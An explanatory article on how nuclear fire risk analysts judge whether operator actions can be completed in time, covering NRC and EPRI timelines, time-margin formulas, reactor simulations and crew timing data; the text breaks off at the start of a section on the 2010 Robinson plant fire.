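# Feasibility and time margins of operator actions in probabilistic risk assessment

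## The question the analysis asks and the timeline it uses

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how often accidents will happen at a complex installation such as a nuclear power plant, using a model that combines equipment failures with human failures. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of a PRA in which analysts identify the human actions that matter and estimate how likely they are to fail.

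Many of those actions have a deadline set by a physical process, such as a tank draining or a fire spreading along a cable, and have no effect if they come too late. HRA analysts therefore compare the time available for an action with the time people need to carry it out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) have worked out this comparison in detail for fires.

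### How a human action enters the model

A PRA starts with initiating events, such as a burst pipe, a loss of outside power or a fire, and an estimate of how often each occurs. An event tree then branches on whether each safety function works or fails, until every path ends in a safe plant or a damaged one. Fault trees supply probabilities for the branches by tracing the failure of a system, such as emergency cooling, back to the pumps, valves and power supplies whose failure could cause it. The training slides in NRC and EPRI's *Basics of Nuclear Power Plant Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2011) place HRA after these trees are built and before the final calculation.

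The analyst represents an operator's action in the model as a human failure event, meaning that operators fail to do the action correctly in time, and assigns it a human error probability (HEP). Suppose, with invented figures, that a fire occurs once in 1,000 years and damages the reactor core unless an operator closes a valve. If the analyst assumes the operator will fail, the HEP is 1.0 and the modeled frequency of core damage from this fire is once in 1,000 years. If the analyst instead "credits" the action, or counts on it, with an HEP of 0.01, the frequency falls by a factor of 100, to once in 100,000 years.

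Methods for estimating human error probability (HEP) rate the conditions that make people more or less likely to err, such as the clarity of the alarms, the quality of the procedure, how often crews have practised, and how much stress they are under. All of these can be favourable for a job that takes 30 minutes when the plant allows 20. Time is usually rated too, but as one influence among ten, which treats it as a matter of degree even when there is too little of it to finish the job. An analyst who went straight to the ratings could therefore assign a small HEP to an action that nobody can complete in time.

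In NRC and EPRI's *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire Human Reliability Analysis Guidelines* (NUREG-1921, 2012), the analyst first makes a go/no-go judgement about whether an action can succeed, and estimates how often it fails only if the answer is "go". Lack of time is one of several reasons for a "no-go"; others include too few people or a missing alarm. NRC and EPRI want analysts to revisit this judgement as the fire modelling improves, because better information can show that an action they had ruled out is feasible, or that one they had accepted is not.

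### The timeline

NRC and EPRI draw a separate timeline for each human failure event. It uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Start time | The start of the event: either the reactor trip (its rapid shutdown) or the start of the fire |
| Tsw | System time window | From T0 until the action no longer helps, typically because the core or a component has suffered irreversible damage |
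| Tdelay | Delay time | From T0 until operators acknowledge the cue |
| Tavail | Time available | Tsw minus Tdelay |
| Tcog | Cognition time | Detecting, diagnosing and deciding |
| Texe | Execution time | Travelling, collecting tools, putting on protective equipment and operating the plant equipment |
| Treqd | Time required | Tcog plus Texe |

Fire PRAs normally assume that the fire and the reactor trip begin together, unless something about the scenario pulls them well apart.

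The system time window is how long the plant can go without the action before the damage is permanent. Engineers calculate it from the physics of the plant, and the HRA analyst treats it as fixed.

The delay time runs up to the cue, which is the alarm, reading, procedure step or plant condition that indicates that operators need to act. It depends on both the plant and the crew. If the cue is a low-level alarm on a tank, the delay is the time the tank takes to drain to the alarm point plus the time the operator takes to acknowledge the alarm. If the cue is a step in the fire procedure, the delay is the time the crew takes to reach that step. Because the window is fixed, each minute of delay reduces the time available by a minute, so a crew can respond quickly to an alarm and still be too late if the alarm came late.

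Delay ends when operators acknowledge the cue, and cognition begins with detection. An analyst could therefore mistakenly count the same minutes under both, which would understate the spare time, or under neither, which would overstate it.

With the two times in hand, the analyst can express the spare time as a percentage of the time required:

Tavail = Tsw − Tdelay

Treqd = Tcog + Texe

Time margin = (Tavail − Treqd) / Treqd × 100%

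In one of NRC and EPRI's illustrations, the system time window is 6 hours, the cue occurs at 90 minutes, and operators can set a valve by hand within 35 minutes. The time available is 360 − 90 = 270 minutes. If the total time required is 35 minutes, the margin is (270 − 35) / 35, or about 671%. Raising the 35 minutes to 40 would lower the margin to 575%, which would not change any decision.

NRC and EPRI define the time margin in words as the ratio of the time available to the time required, but their equation subtracts the time required first, so it gives the excess time as a percentage of the time required. For the valve, the plain ratio would be 270 / 35, or about 771%, rather than 671%. The two figures always differ by exactly 100 percentage points, which hardly matters for the valve but matters a great deal when the margin is small. A margin of 100% means no spare time if it is a ratio,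 but if it comes from the equation, it means the time available is twice the time required.

The equation is the one to follow. It also agrees with earlier usage in the NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007). In that report, an action that takes 15 minutes in a demonstration but would still prevent damage if it took 30 has a margin of 100%.

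### A worked example: the relief valves

NUREG-1852 also contains a minute-by-minute example that an expert panel worked through at an NRC meeting in April 2004. The plant is a pressurized-water reactor, in which high pressure keeps the cooling water liquid, with power-operated relief valves that can release pressure. A fire in a certain area may open those valves when they should stay shut. Coolant then escapes, and the plant may have a significant loss-of-coolant accident as well as the fire.

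When the crew finds a fire in that area, the plant's procedure has them send an equipment operator to pull the fuses that feed the valves, so that the valves cannot open. The crew does not have to diagnose anything further, because the fire alone is reason to act.

Timing starts at the first indication of a fire. Detecting and locating the fire takes 5 minutes, during which the crew also gets out the right procedure. Sending someone to pull the fuses takes another 4 minutes: one to brief the operator, one to walk to the cabinet, one to find and pull the fuses, and one to report back. The crew has 20 minutes from detection before the trouble starts. The time required is 5 + 4 = 9 minutes, so the margin is (20 − 9) / 9, or 122%.

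These figures are assumptions made for an exercise, not measurements from a plant. But the experts, one of them a former operator, accepted the 4 minutes as reasonable for many plants.

In the notation of NUREG-1921, the 20 minutes are Tavail, the 5 minutes are Tcog and the 4 minutes are Texe. Tdelay is any time the fire burned unnoticed before the 20 minutes began.

An analyst could defend a different split. If the cue is a confirmed fire in a known room rather than the first alarm, the 5 minutes become part of the delay. The time available then falls to 15 minutes, the time required falls to 4, and the margin rises to (15 − 4) / 4, or 275%, although the crew has 11 minutes to spare in both versions. A percentage margin therefore means little unless the reader knows where the analyst ended the delay. The NRC counted the 5 minutes as part of the time required, which gives the lower and more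 cautious figure.

### Feasible and reliable

An action passes the timing test if the time available exceeds the time required, meaning the margin is above zero. If it fails, NRC and EPRI have the analyst set the HEP to 1.0 or leave the action out of the model. Either way, the risk figure includes no benefit from the action. If the relief valves allowed 9 minutes instead of 20, the time available would only equal the time required, and pulling the fuses would count as infeasible.

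Feasibility is a low standard. In the NRC's glossary, an action that succeeds within the available time on one attempt out of three is feasible. A reliable action is one that different crews can repeat dependably, with a high success rate, under the varying conditions expected in a real event. Every reliable action is feasible, but many feasible actions do not meet this definition. For example, if the median crew needs 19 minutes for a job and 20 are available, the job is feasible based on the median time, but a good share of crews might finish late.

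How analysts treat reliability depends on the decision they are supporting. NUREG-1852 is written for reviewers who must accept or reject a plant's proposal, so it treats reliability as a second yes-or-no test, in which the plant must show enough extra time to cover what a demonstration cannot reproduce. The 2004 panel, convened for a rule that the NRC later abandoned, arrived at roughly twice the demonstrated time. In a PRA, analysts express reliability as an HEP, which is normally below 1.0 for a feasible action and depends partly on the amount of spare time.

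### Where the term came from, and the guidance in use

According to NRC and EPRI, the use of "feasibility" in HRA appears to go back to requests from plants to use people in place of fire barriers. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant damaged cables for redundant sets of shutdown equipment, and the NRC responded in 1980 by issuing Appendix R to its reactor regulations. Where redundant equipment shares a fire area, Appendix R requires one of three protections: a three-hour fire barrier; a one-hour barrier with detectors and automatic suppression; or more than 20 feet (6.1 metres) of clear space with detectors and automatic suppression.

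In the early 1990s, Thermo-Lag, a fire barrier material installed at many plants, was found not to last for the required time. Inspectors later found plants that had neither upgraded nor replaced it. Some were relying on operator manual actions, in which people leave the main control room to work equipment by hand so that the reactor can reach and hold hot shutdown. In 2002 the NRC told the industry that unapproved manual actions did not comply with Appendix R. An industry representative replied that the practice was widespread and predated the Thermo-Lag problems. Plants could still apply for exemptions, and the NRC's reviewers needed criteria for judging when a manual action could substitute for a fire barrier.

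The main guidance documents, in order, are these:

- NUREG/CR-6850 (September 2005) is the joint NRC and EPRI method for fire PRA. It tells analysts how to identify human failure events and assign rough screening HEPs, but offers no method for best estimates.
- NUREG-1852 (October 2007) holds the criteria for operator manual actions. The NRC wrote it for its own staff, as an aid in reviewing exemption requests.
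- NUREG-1921 (July 2012) brings feasibility and the timeline into fire HRA, and gives three ways of arriving at an HEP, from quick screening to detailed analysis.
- NRC and EPRI's Supplement 1 to the *Fire Human Reliability Analysis Guidelines* (2020) covers fires that drive the crew out of the main control room or leave the room useless. It deals with the qualitative side, including feasibility and timing.
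- NRC and EPRI's Supplement 2 to the *Fire Human Reliability Analysis Guidelines* (October 2023) adds HEPs for the same situations, among them the chance that the crew fails to decide to leave.

Neither supplement replaces the 2012 guidelines. NRC and EPRI describe Supplement 1 as building on them, and Supplement 2 keeps their HRA process unchanged.

The underlying regulations may change sooner. In July 2026 the federal fire protection rule still referred to Appendix R, according to the eCFR, the US government's online text of its regulations. But an executive order of May 2025 had directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance, and on July 1, 2026 the agency proposed a 553-page package of changes to reactor licensing. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026), the NRC's chairman wanted a final version to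 reach the commission around the end of the year. One measure would let plants use PRA results, including the estimated frequency of core damage, to help show that a change to the plant does not need the NRC's prior approval. If the NRC adopts it, more decisions will depend on figures that include HEPs.

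## Estimating the time available

To estimate the time available, an analyst chooses the outcome that the action should prevent, calculates how long the plant takes to reach it, and subtracts the time at which the cue appears.

### Choosing the outcome to avoid

In most PRAs the outcome is core damage, which has no universal numerical definition. The US standard for PRAs describes it as a core that has lost its water cover and heated up until severe fuel damage is likely. Simulations need a numerical threshold, so the NRC's *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Specific Success Criteria* (NUREG-1953, 2011) counts the core as damaged once the hottest part of the cladding, the metal tubing around the fuel, reaches 2,200°F (1,204°C). At about 1,580°C the cladding starts to react much more energetically with steam. In the NRC's trial simulations, the cladding always reached the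 1,204°C threshold before that point, but not excessively early.

A more cautious analyst could end the time available when the water falls to the top of the fuel, rather than at core damage. In the NRC's simulations of a total power failure at the Surry plant in Virginia, the water reached that level between half an hour and three hours before core damage, so this choice would shorten the time available by that much.

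### A calculation by hand

In the NRC's *Compendium of Analyses to Investigate Select Level 1 Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (NUREG/CR-7177, 2014), analysts work through the estimate for Byron Unit 1, a pressurized-water reactor in Illinois. The reactor trips and loses all cooling, including the main and auxiliary feedwater that supplies its steam generators. These are the heat exchangers in which reactor coolant boils a separate body of water. The fuel still gives off decay heat, which the analysts approximate, from 50 seconds after the trip, as

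Q(t) = 0.1177 × Q0 × t^(−0.24)

where Q0 is full power (3,586.6 megawatts) and t is the time in seconds. After an hour the formula gives about 1.6% of full power, or 59 megawatts. That heat boils away the plant's water in three stages:

1. The steam generators hold 210,950 kg of water, which takes about 301,000 megajoules to boil. The decay heat adds up to that amount after 68 minutes, and the steam generators are then dry.
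2. The reactor coolant system holds 217,000 kg of water above the fuel. About 44,000 kg spills out through relief valves as the water heats and expands, and the other 173,000 kg boils. The water reaches the top of the fuel at 116 minutes.
3. The water continues to fall through the core. When it covers only about 10% of the fuel's height, the cladding reaches 2,200°F. This happens at 149 minutes.

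MELCOR, the NRC's accident simulation code, gives 66, 117 and 154 minutes for the same three points. The first two results are a good check on the hand method, but the third is a weaker one because the analysts took the 10% figure from a MELCOR run. When they used the water level from a different MELCOR scenario, they got 141 minutes. The hand calculation also ignores leaks from the reactor coolant pump seals, which can drain the system much sooner.

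The system time window is a little shorter than the time to core damage, because restored cooling needs time to work. In one of the Surry simulations, damage began at 2.14 hours. Restarting the injection pumps at 1.64 hours prevented the fuel from melting, but restarting them at 2.14 hours did not, so the deadline lay between those times. In NUREG/CR-7177, the NRC found that fuel temperatures generally begin to fall within five to ten minutes of restoring injection. Subtracting ten minutes gives a cautious window of about 144 minutes, rather than 154, for restarting injection at Byron. Operators would have to start earlier if they first needed to realign and reset equipment.

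### How far the window moves

NUREG-1953 analyzes a loss of feedwater at Surry. Main feedwater stops, auxiliary feedwater is unavailable, and the plant relies on "feed and bleed", in which a pump injects water into the reactor system and a relief valve lets heat out. This works until the pump's storage tank runs low. The analysts assumed that nobody refills the tank and that the pump cannot reuse the water that collects at the bottom of the containment building.

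| Event | Trip at once | Trip after 29 seconds | Trip after 27 seconds, 13.9% more power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam generators dry | 1.11 hours | 0.63 hours | 0.58 hours |
| Storage tank low | 9.43 hours | 8.35 hours | 8.24 hours |
| Core damage | 13.53 hours | 11.80 hours | 11.68 hours |

If the reactor trips 29 seconds late, core damage occurs 1.7 hours earlier. In 29 seconds at full power, a reactor produces roughly as much heat as its fuel gives off in half an hour, starting an hour after shutdown, so the steam generators dry out 29 minutes sooner. Also raising the power by 13.9% brings core damage forward by only another seven minutes.

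The range is wider in a station blackout, in which the plant loses all alternating-current power. Two important unknowns are how fast coolant leaks through the pump seals and whether a steam-driven feedwater pump, which needs no such power, keeps running. The NRC simulated these combinations for Surry:

| Seal leak per pump, per minute | Steam-driven feedwater pump | Safety valve | Core damage |
|---|---|---|---|
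| 500 gallons (1,890 litres) | Fails to start | Works | 2.1 hours |
| 500 gallons | Runs | Works | 2.3 hours |
| 182 gallons (689 litres) | Fails to start | Works | 3.1 hours |
| 182 gallons | Runs | Works | 4.8 hours |
| 21 gallons (79 litres) | Fails to start | Sticks open | 2.6 hours |
| 21 gallons | Fails to start | Works | 3.4 hours |
| 21 gallons | Stops after 4 hours | Sticks open | 8.8 hours |
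| 21 gallons | Stops after 4 hours | Works | 10.9 hours |
| 21 gallons | Runs until its tank is empty | Sticks open | 13.8 hours |
| 21 gallons | Runs until its tank is empty | Works | 16.3 hours |

A working feedwater pump adds almost 13 hours to the time available with the smallest leak but only about seven minutes with the largest, because the reactor then loses its coolant through the seals however well the steam generators are working. An analyst therefore cannot work out the effect of an assumption in one scenario and apply it to all the others.

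Leak size also has the largest effect on the time to core damage in a Byron scenario in which the reactor is already shut down and coolant escapes through a broken pipe. Core damage occurs after 3.34 hours in the base case, 40 minutes if the hole is five times as large, and almost 24 hours if it is one-twentieth the size. Cutting the decay heat by a quarter adds only seven minutes.

Sometimes a small change in assumptions removes the deadline. In another Byron scenario, which starts with the loss of one electrical supply, damage begins at 1.91 hours in the base case. With either an earlier trip, at 11 seconds, or 20% less decay heat, the fuel heats up but never reaches the damage temperature.

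### When the cue appears

The cue can move independently of the damage. Another set of Surry simulations has a one-inch (2.5 cm) break in a coolant pipe, with injection pumps again drawing on a storage tank and no way to reuse the water. Suppose that a low tank level is the crew's cue to find more water. With three pumps running, the tank is low at 4.30 hours and core damage begins at 9.93 hours. If operators stop two of the pumps after 15 minutes, the tank lasts until 5.80 hours but damage still begins at about 10.0 hours. Taking core damage as the end of the window and ignoring the seconds needed to acknowledge the alarm, the time available is:

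Three pumps: 9.93 − 4.30 = 5.63 hours

One pump after 15 minutes: 10.0 − 5.80 = 4.2 hours

Saving water makes the window slightly longer but also delays the alarm, so the time available falls by 1.4 hours. The NRC modelled these pump changes crudely and advises caution with the results. The results still show why an analyst needs to take the timing of the cue and the timing of the damage from the same simulation.

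During a fire, the crew may have to follow emergency and fire procedures at the same time, so they may reach the step that serves as their cue later than in other accidents. Fire-damaged cables can also set off false alarms, produce false readings, or start and stop equipment. NUREG-1921, published by the NRC and EPRI, tells analysts who reuse timings from a PRA of non-fire accidents to lengthen the delay in both situations, but it does not specify by how much.

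A crew needs time to rule out false readings. For example, it can dismiss a sudden high core temperature reading only after checking that there was no rising trend beforehand and that related readings are steady. Under one passage of NUREG-1921, analysts add this checking to the time required, while under another they extend the delay when a fire causes false alarms. As with the relief-valve fuses, counting the time as delay instead of time required changes the percentage margin but not the spare minutes.

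The NRC and EPRI call the delay after a fire starts a source of modelling uncertainty. It depends partly on how quickly the fire grows, how soon detectors respond and how air moves through the room. Fire PRAs usually estimate detection and suppression from records of how long past fires burned, so these influences are mixed into the data and the HRA analyst may be unable to separate them. A five-minute error in the delay is a quarter of a 20-minute window.

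### Two clocks for fires

In NUREG-1852 the NRC distinguishes between preventive and reactive actions, and starts the clock differently for each.

Preventive actions are those the fire procedure calls for as soon as the crew has detected and located the fire, even if all the equipment is still working normally. Pulling the relief-valve fuses in the 2004 expert panel's example is a preventive action. As in that example, the time available starts at the first indication of fire, so it excludes any time the fire burned undetected.

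Reactive actions respond to something the fire has already done, such as causing a valve to close and cut off feedwater. The crew has to notice the change and work out what to do. Because the fire could damage the equipment at almost any time, the NRC has analysts assume the damage happens when it would leave the least time to respond, and measure the available time from that moment.

An equipment failure often leaves operators the least time when it happens early in the accident. Losing feedwater soon after a trip leaves less time than losing it later, because there is more decay heat. But the NRC also gives an example in which a later failure leaves less time. If a diesel generator loses its cooling water before anyone needs it, operators can keep it switched off until they restore the water. If it is already running and supplying power, it could fail within three minutes. An analyst who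 always assumed that damage occurs at the start of the accident would miss this shorter deadline.

A fire can also cause the failure that an action is meant to prevent before the operator completes the action. If a fire could reasonably open the relief valves before the operator has pulled the fuses, the NRC has the analyst count the time needed to return the equipment to the right state as well as the time to pull the fuses.

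### Pessimistic and best-estimate windows

An analyst can handle uncertainty about the fire by making pessimistic assumptions. In the NRC's example, the analyst assumes that the fire immediately destroys everything in a given location and that the crew detects it late. This avoids modeling how the fire spreads. Alternatively, the analyst can make a best estimate by modeling when particular fires would damage each piece of equipment, allowing for differences in detectors, airflow, the fire's position and combustible material temporarily left nearby.

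Suppose a pessimistic calculation gives the crew 12 minutes for an action that takes 15. The action would be infeasible if the 12 minutes were a realistic estimate, but because the estimate is pessimistic, section 4.2.1 of NUREG-1852 gives the plant several options. It can redo the calculation with more realistic assumptions or shorten the action, for instance by using more people. It can also keep the 12-minute figure and explain why the time available would exceed 15 minutes if the pessimism were removed.

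That last argument is weak unless the analyst can show how much time the pessimistic assumptions account for. Here they must account for more than three minutes, and to show this the analyst needs at least a rough version of the realistic calculation they had avoided. The NRC accepts that more calculations may be necessary when the effect of the assumptions is hard to estimate.

It can also be hard to tell which assumptions are pessimistic. In its analysis of a loss of feedwater at Surry, the NRC assumed that operators do not start injection by hand, so injection begins late. This is pessimistic for judging whether one relief valve can keep the core cool, but it may be optimistic for judging how long the storage tank lasts, because an earlier start could empty the tank sooner.

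Another risk is counting the same pessimism twice. In NUREG-1852, the NRC also lets plants cite pessimistic assumptions as evidence that an action is reliable. If a plant has already used the extra minutes from those assumptions to make up for a shortfall in the time window, it can't count them again to cover a locked door or a slower crew.

A best estimate avoids this argument, but it takes more work and applies only to the plant and scenarios modelled. The NRC has published best-estimate accident timings for individual plants, including Byron in 2016 and Duane Arnold in 2020 (Buell and others).

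### Treating the window as one number

Treating the system time window as fixed, or as what the NRC and EPRI call a "static input," is practical because analysts cannot simulate each of the tens of thousands of failure combinations in a PRA. Many scenarios therefore share a window.

A single time window can't fit every Surry blackout, because the time available depends on how fast the seals leak. The NRC's risk model for the plant gives a 79% chance that they leak 21 gallons a minute per pump and a chance of about 20% that they leak 182 gallons. If the steam-driven pump keeps running, core damage comes at 16.3 hours with the smaller leak and at 4.8 hours with the larger. Using 16.3 hours for every blackout would overstate the window by more than 11 hours in about one in five, and using 4.8 hours would understate it by as much in most of the others. The NRC suggests splitting a group of scenarios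 when one assumption has a large effect, which here would give each leak size its own window.

Analysts can also run many simulations with different inputs. For a loss of all feedwater, the NRC ran MELCOR 100 times, varying the power level, the time of the trip, the size of the relief valve and the time at which operators start injection, among other inputs. The fraction of runs that end in core damage includes the uncertainty about the time available in the failure probability. An earlier analysis with MAAP4, the code that the US nuclear industry uses most for this purpose, gave a similar fraction with the same input assumptions, although agreement between two codes is weaker evidence than agreement with a real accident.

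A harder problem is that the crew's actions can change the time window. When analysts of the Byron shutdown leak simulated operators slowly lowering the pressure in the steam generators to improve cooling, core damage came 1.12 hours earlier. In a Surry accident that starts with a burst steam generator tube, core damage comes at about 38 hours in the base case, but at between 5 and 8 hours if a relief valve sticks open or operators hold it open. If operators inject only enough water to keep the core covered, there is no damage within 72 hours. Some of these actions go against the plant's procedures, and the NRC included them as illustrations. But they show that calculating even a "static" window requires an assumption about what the crew does.

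Dynamic PRA addresses this by simulating the plant and the people together, so that each affects the other as the accident unfolds. *Integrated Fire Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Modeling in Support of Operational Efficiency* (Kaspar, Ratté and colleagues, 2022) describes a step in this direction. Current fire PRAs use separate models to calculate when a fire damages equipment and when firefighters put it out. A group at the University of Illinois linked a simulation of the fire to one of the fire crew, so that the crew's progress affects how the fire develops. In one important fire scenario, the estimated frequency of core damage fell by half.

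The group also changed how the analysis handles uncertainty and connects to the plant's PRA, so the link between fire and crew may not explain the whole reduction. The simulated people are firefighters rather than control-room operators, and the project's experiments tested only how they search for a fire. The result bears on how long equipment survives, and therefore on how much time operators have, but it does not show how the operators' own decisions would change that time.

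## Estimating the time required

The time required consists of cognition and execution, which often take place in different parts of the plant. In a typical fire response, the crew in the main control room decides what to do, and an operator then walks to a valve, pump or electrical cabinet elsewhere and works it by hand. Analysts usually time cognition and execution separately, because a method that suits one may be of little use for the other.

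### Sources for cognition and execution

NRC and EPRI regard simulator observation as the best source of data on cognition time. A training simulator reproduces the plant's control room, so an analyst can present a crew with the alarms and readings of an accident and record how long the crew takes to decide.

A useful source for execution time is a job performance measure, an operator training exercise in which an evaluator watches and times a single task. If none exists, an operator can do a walk-through, going to the equipment and showing each step, or a talk-through, describing the steps and estimating how long each would take.

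| Source | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator observation | Cognition, and execution inside the control room | Leaves out travel and work elsewhere in the plant |
| Job performance measure | Execution at the equipment | The operator already knows which task to do |
| Walk-through | Travel, access and tools, and any diagnosis done outside the control room | The operator may only mime the slowest steps |
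| Talk-through | Actions that nobody can safely rehearse | Depends on the operator's judgment |
| Timing of a similar action | Execution of an action much like one already timed | Fails if the route, tools or conditions differ |

Analysts often want to reuse timings from a PRA of non-fire accidents in a fire PRA. Reusing the times for cognition is reasonable if the fire has not damaged the instruments. Emergency procedures are based on the plant's symptoms rather than their cause, so the crew follows much the same steps with or without a fire. If the fire has affected some of the cues, diagnosis may take longer, and NRC and EPRI consider simulator observation most valuable in these cases.

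Execution times for control-room actions also carry over unless smoke or another hazard has reached the room. Outside the control room, a fire can block the usual route or add work, such as disabling a piece of equipment before repositioning it, so the execution times need to be reassessed.

An estimate can also be too short because the analyst leaves out small tasks. In NUREG-1852, the NRC counts everything from the first sign of fire to the final report. The control room crew finds the right fire plan, calls out the fire brigade, and locates and briefs an operator. The operator collects the procedure, a radio and any tools, travels to the equipment, and may have to wait for a colleague to finish an earlier step. The operator then does the job, checks that it worked, and tells the control room. In the relief-valve example, finding and pulling the fuses took only one of the four minutes of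 execution.

### Running a demonstration

The NRC wants a plant to demonstrate an operator manual action before relying on it. According to Section 4.2.11 of NUREG-1852, plant staff should act out the whole response as far as they safely can and time all the diagnosis and execution.

For the demonstration, the plant picks an established crew at random and is not allowed to choose only from crews that have recently trained. The crew has the minimum number of staff. In the simulator, it sees the pattern of alarms and readings that the fire would produce, and has to recognize the problem, get out the procedures and summon the people it needs. If a real fire would require the control room to direct several teams at once, the crew does so in the demonstration, along with its other duties.

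The same realism applies outside the control room. The operator has to fetch keys, ladders, flashlights and special tools from where the plant normally keeps them. If a valve's handwheel tends to be stiff, nobody loosens it beforehand. An operator who would need breathing apparatus in a real fire puts it on, works in it and communicates through it. Lighting and noise should also match the expected conditions where safe and practical.

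In a demonstration, people start from where they would typically be, which may be the far side of the plant. Someone doing maintenance may need to put equipment back in order before leaving it, and that time counts if doing so is a normal part of the person's work. If the control room might have to send someone to find a worker who cannot hear a call, the demonstration includes the search.

Some steps, such as closing a valve that must stay open during operation, are unsafe on a running reactor. The NRC prefers that plant staff time these steps during a shutdown or while the system is out of service. If staff have to rely on judgment instead, they should use a process that keeps the estimates reasonable, such as asking several people independently.

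One demonstration can represent several actions if their tasks, timing, locations and surroundings are similar enough and the plant can justify the comparison. For example, a timed walk to one electrical cabinet could represent a walk to another nearby, but not if the second route passes close to the fire.

Regular training may be enough to keep crews proficient at simple actions. The NRC asks for repeat demonstrations of complex actions, such as those in which several people must act in a fixed order, the alarms are hard to interpret, or an operator must make delicate adjustments under time pressure. Repeat demonstrations can also reveal changes at the plant, such as a route that is no longer open. But only one crew may perform the demonstration in a training cycle, so a plant can rely on an action for some time before all its crews have demonstrated it.

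### What a demonstration leaves out

Even a careful demonstration differs from a fire in several ways that affect timing:

- **Conditions near the fire.** The plant is unlikely to fill a corridor with smoke or toxic gas. It may also leave out heat, water on the floor, fire hoses across the route, crowding, or radiation that would require protective clothing.
- **Unexpected faults.** An operator may meet a locked door, a handwheel that has become stiff or a radio that works only intermittently.
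- **Other fires.** The exercise covers one fire location and one set of starting positions, while a different fire could force people to take longer routes.
- **Work that the operator could only describe or mime.** Pretending to turn a handwheel does not show how long the valve takes to move.
- **Differences between people.** Operators vary in strength, memory and how they react to smoke, a face mask or a deadline. Crews also vary in how well they work together.

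The NRC does not expect personal differences to cause major delays, because the people involved are trained and experienced, but it does expect the analyst to check this for the action in question. For example, a small difference in strength could matter for turning a large valve by hand but not for pressing a button.

The more realistic the demonstration, the less time the plant has to add to the measured time afterwards. For example, the measured time includes the effect of breathing apparatus only if the operator wore it during the demonstration. Otherwise, the plant has to add time for it, along with everything else the exercise left out. The plant can estimate this extra time more easily when the record shows which steps the crew performed and which it only simulated.

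### Why analysts collect a range of times

NRC and EPRI give the example of an operator aligning a valve by hand. The quickest response takes 15 to 20 minutes, but 65 crews have completed the job performance measure within 35 minutes, so the analyst should use 35 minutes rather than 20.

Suppose we add to their example an available time of 30 minutes. An estimate of 20 minutes gives a margin of (30 − 20) / 20, or 50%. An estimate of 35 minutes gives (30 − 35) / 35, or −14%, so the action is infeasible. If the average were 25 minutes, the margin would be 20%, even though some crews might finish late.

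The 35 minutes is an upper limit that every crew met, and the slowest crew may have been well inside it. Nor does the record rule out slower crews in future. If the 65 results were independent and came from typical crews, they would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 4.5% of crews taking longer than 35 minutes:

1 − 0.05^(1/65) ≈ 0.045

That calculation covers only the conditions of the exercise, without the smoke, faults and diversions of a real fire.

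A single generous estimate of the time required is enough when there are hours to spare, as in the earlier valve example with a six-hour window. When the time required is close to the time available, NRC and EPRI advise interviewing several operators, because a small change in timing could make the action infeasible or greatly alter its HEP.

Some HRA methods assign HEPs by bands of time margin, so a few extra minutes can move an action into a different band. NRC and EPRI recommend starting with the longer estimate and refining it if the action matters to the overall risk. An analyst can also calculate the result with both estimates to see how much it changes.

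### How far judgments fall short

When the NRC prepared for its 2004 expert panel, it looked for evidence on how long manual actions take and found little. The evidence it found suggested that people tend to underestimate the time. In the most extreme case, the estimate for aligning, starting and controlling a complete train of an injection system was 30 minutes, but a fairly realistic demonstration of this complex job took nearly 90. A train is one of the redundant sets of equipment that pump water into the reactor.

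If the plant had 60 minutes for that job, the original estimate would give a margin of 100%. With the demonstrated time, the margin would be (60 − 90) / 90, or −33%.

NUREG/CR-1278, an older NRC handbook on human reliability, is cited in NUREG-1852 as warning that estimates of how long actions take are often too low, and that a difference of a factor of two from the actual time should not be surprising.

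Neither finding provides a reliable correction factor. The NRC does not give the number of tasks behind its comparison, and it notes that the difference was small in some cases. Doubling every estimate would therefore overcorrect some of them, but it would give only 60 minutes for the injection system, which is still 30 minutes short. The evidence supports measuring how long an action takes more than it supports multiplying an estimate.

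Measurement does not entirely solve this problem. The 90 minutes came from a demonstration, which has its own omissions, so the same job could take even longer during a fire. The NRC similarly concludes that some delays are hard to foresee, particularly when other things are going wrong at the same time.

### How widely crews differ

The International HRA Empirical Study compared the predictions of HRA methods with how crews performed in a research simulator at Halden, Norway. In late 2006, 14 crews, each with three licensed operators, responded to simulated accidents. In one, a steam generator tube burst, letting reactor coolant leak into the steam system. The crews had to identify and isolate the leaking steam generator.

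In the simpler version, the 14 crews took about 10 to 21 minutes, and one missed the study's 20-minute limit. In the harder version, a steam line also broke and the radiation readings that would normally help reveal the tube leak were missing. The crews took about 20 to 45 minutes in this version, and seven missed a 25-minute limit.

In both versions, the slowest crew took more than twice as long as the fastest. The scenario mattered about as much as the crew, since the fastest response to the harder accident took nearly as long as the slowest response to the simpler one. An analyst who used a time from the simpler accident could therefore badly underestimate the time needed for the harder one, even if the data came from qualified crews on the same simulator.

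Fourteen crews are too few to show how often a very slow response occurs, but they are far more informative than a single demonstration. The time taken by one randomly chosen crew has about an even chance of being below the median.

A crew that colleagues rate as average is not necessarily average in speed. Huang, Siu and colleagues (1990) spent a month collecting data at a two-unit plant outside the United States, where they interviewed operators and reviewed videotapes of crews training for a burst steam generator tube. The time crews needed for key actions did not generally correlate well with ratings of team quality, which supports the NRC's preference for choosing a crew at random.

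Analysts differ, as crews do. In a US follow-up study that tested HRA methods against crews at a plant's training simulator, the analysts kept diaries, which showed that some had spent much more time on their analyses than others. Some HRA methods let the analyst decide how deeply to study a scenario, so two people using the same method may not look equally hard for possible delays.

When only a typical time is available, an analyst can assume a spread around it. *InSight-R* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the spread used in the NRC's IDHEAS-ECA method, a lognormal distribution in which 5% of responses take more than 1.585 times the median. If the median is 20 minutes, 5% of responses take longer than about 32 minutes.

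### A plant fire: Robinson, 2010

On March 28, 2010, an electrical fault started a fire at the H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina, and the reactor tripped. The fault and its aftermath threatened the seals on the reactor coolant pumps, which keep reactor water from leaking out along the pump shafts. The plant cools these seals by injecting water into them and by running separate cooling water through a nearby heat exchanger. Either method is enough to protect the seals, but both had problems that evening.

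The minute-by-minute sequence in the NRC's *H. B. Robinson Steam Electric Plant* (2010) makes it possible to follow the crew's response:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
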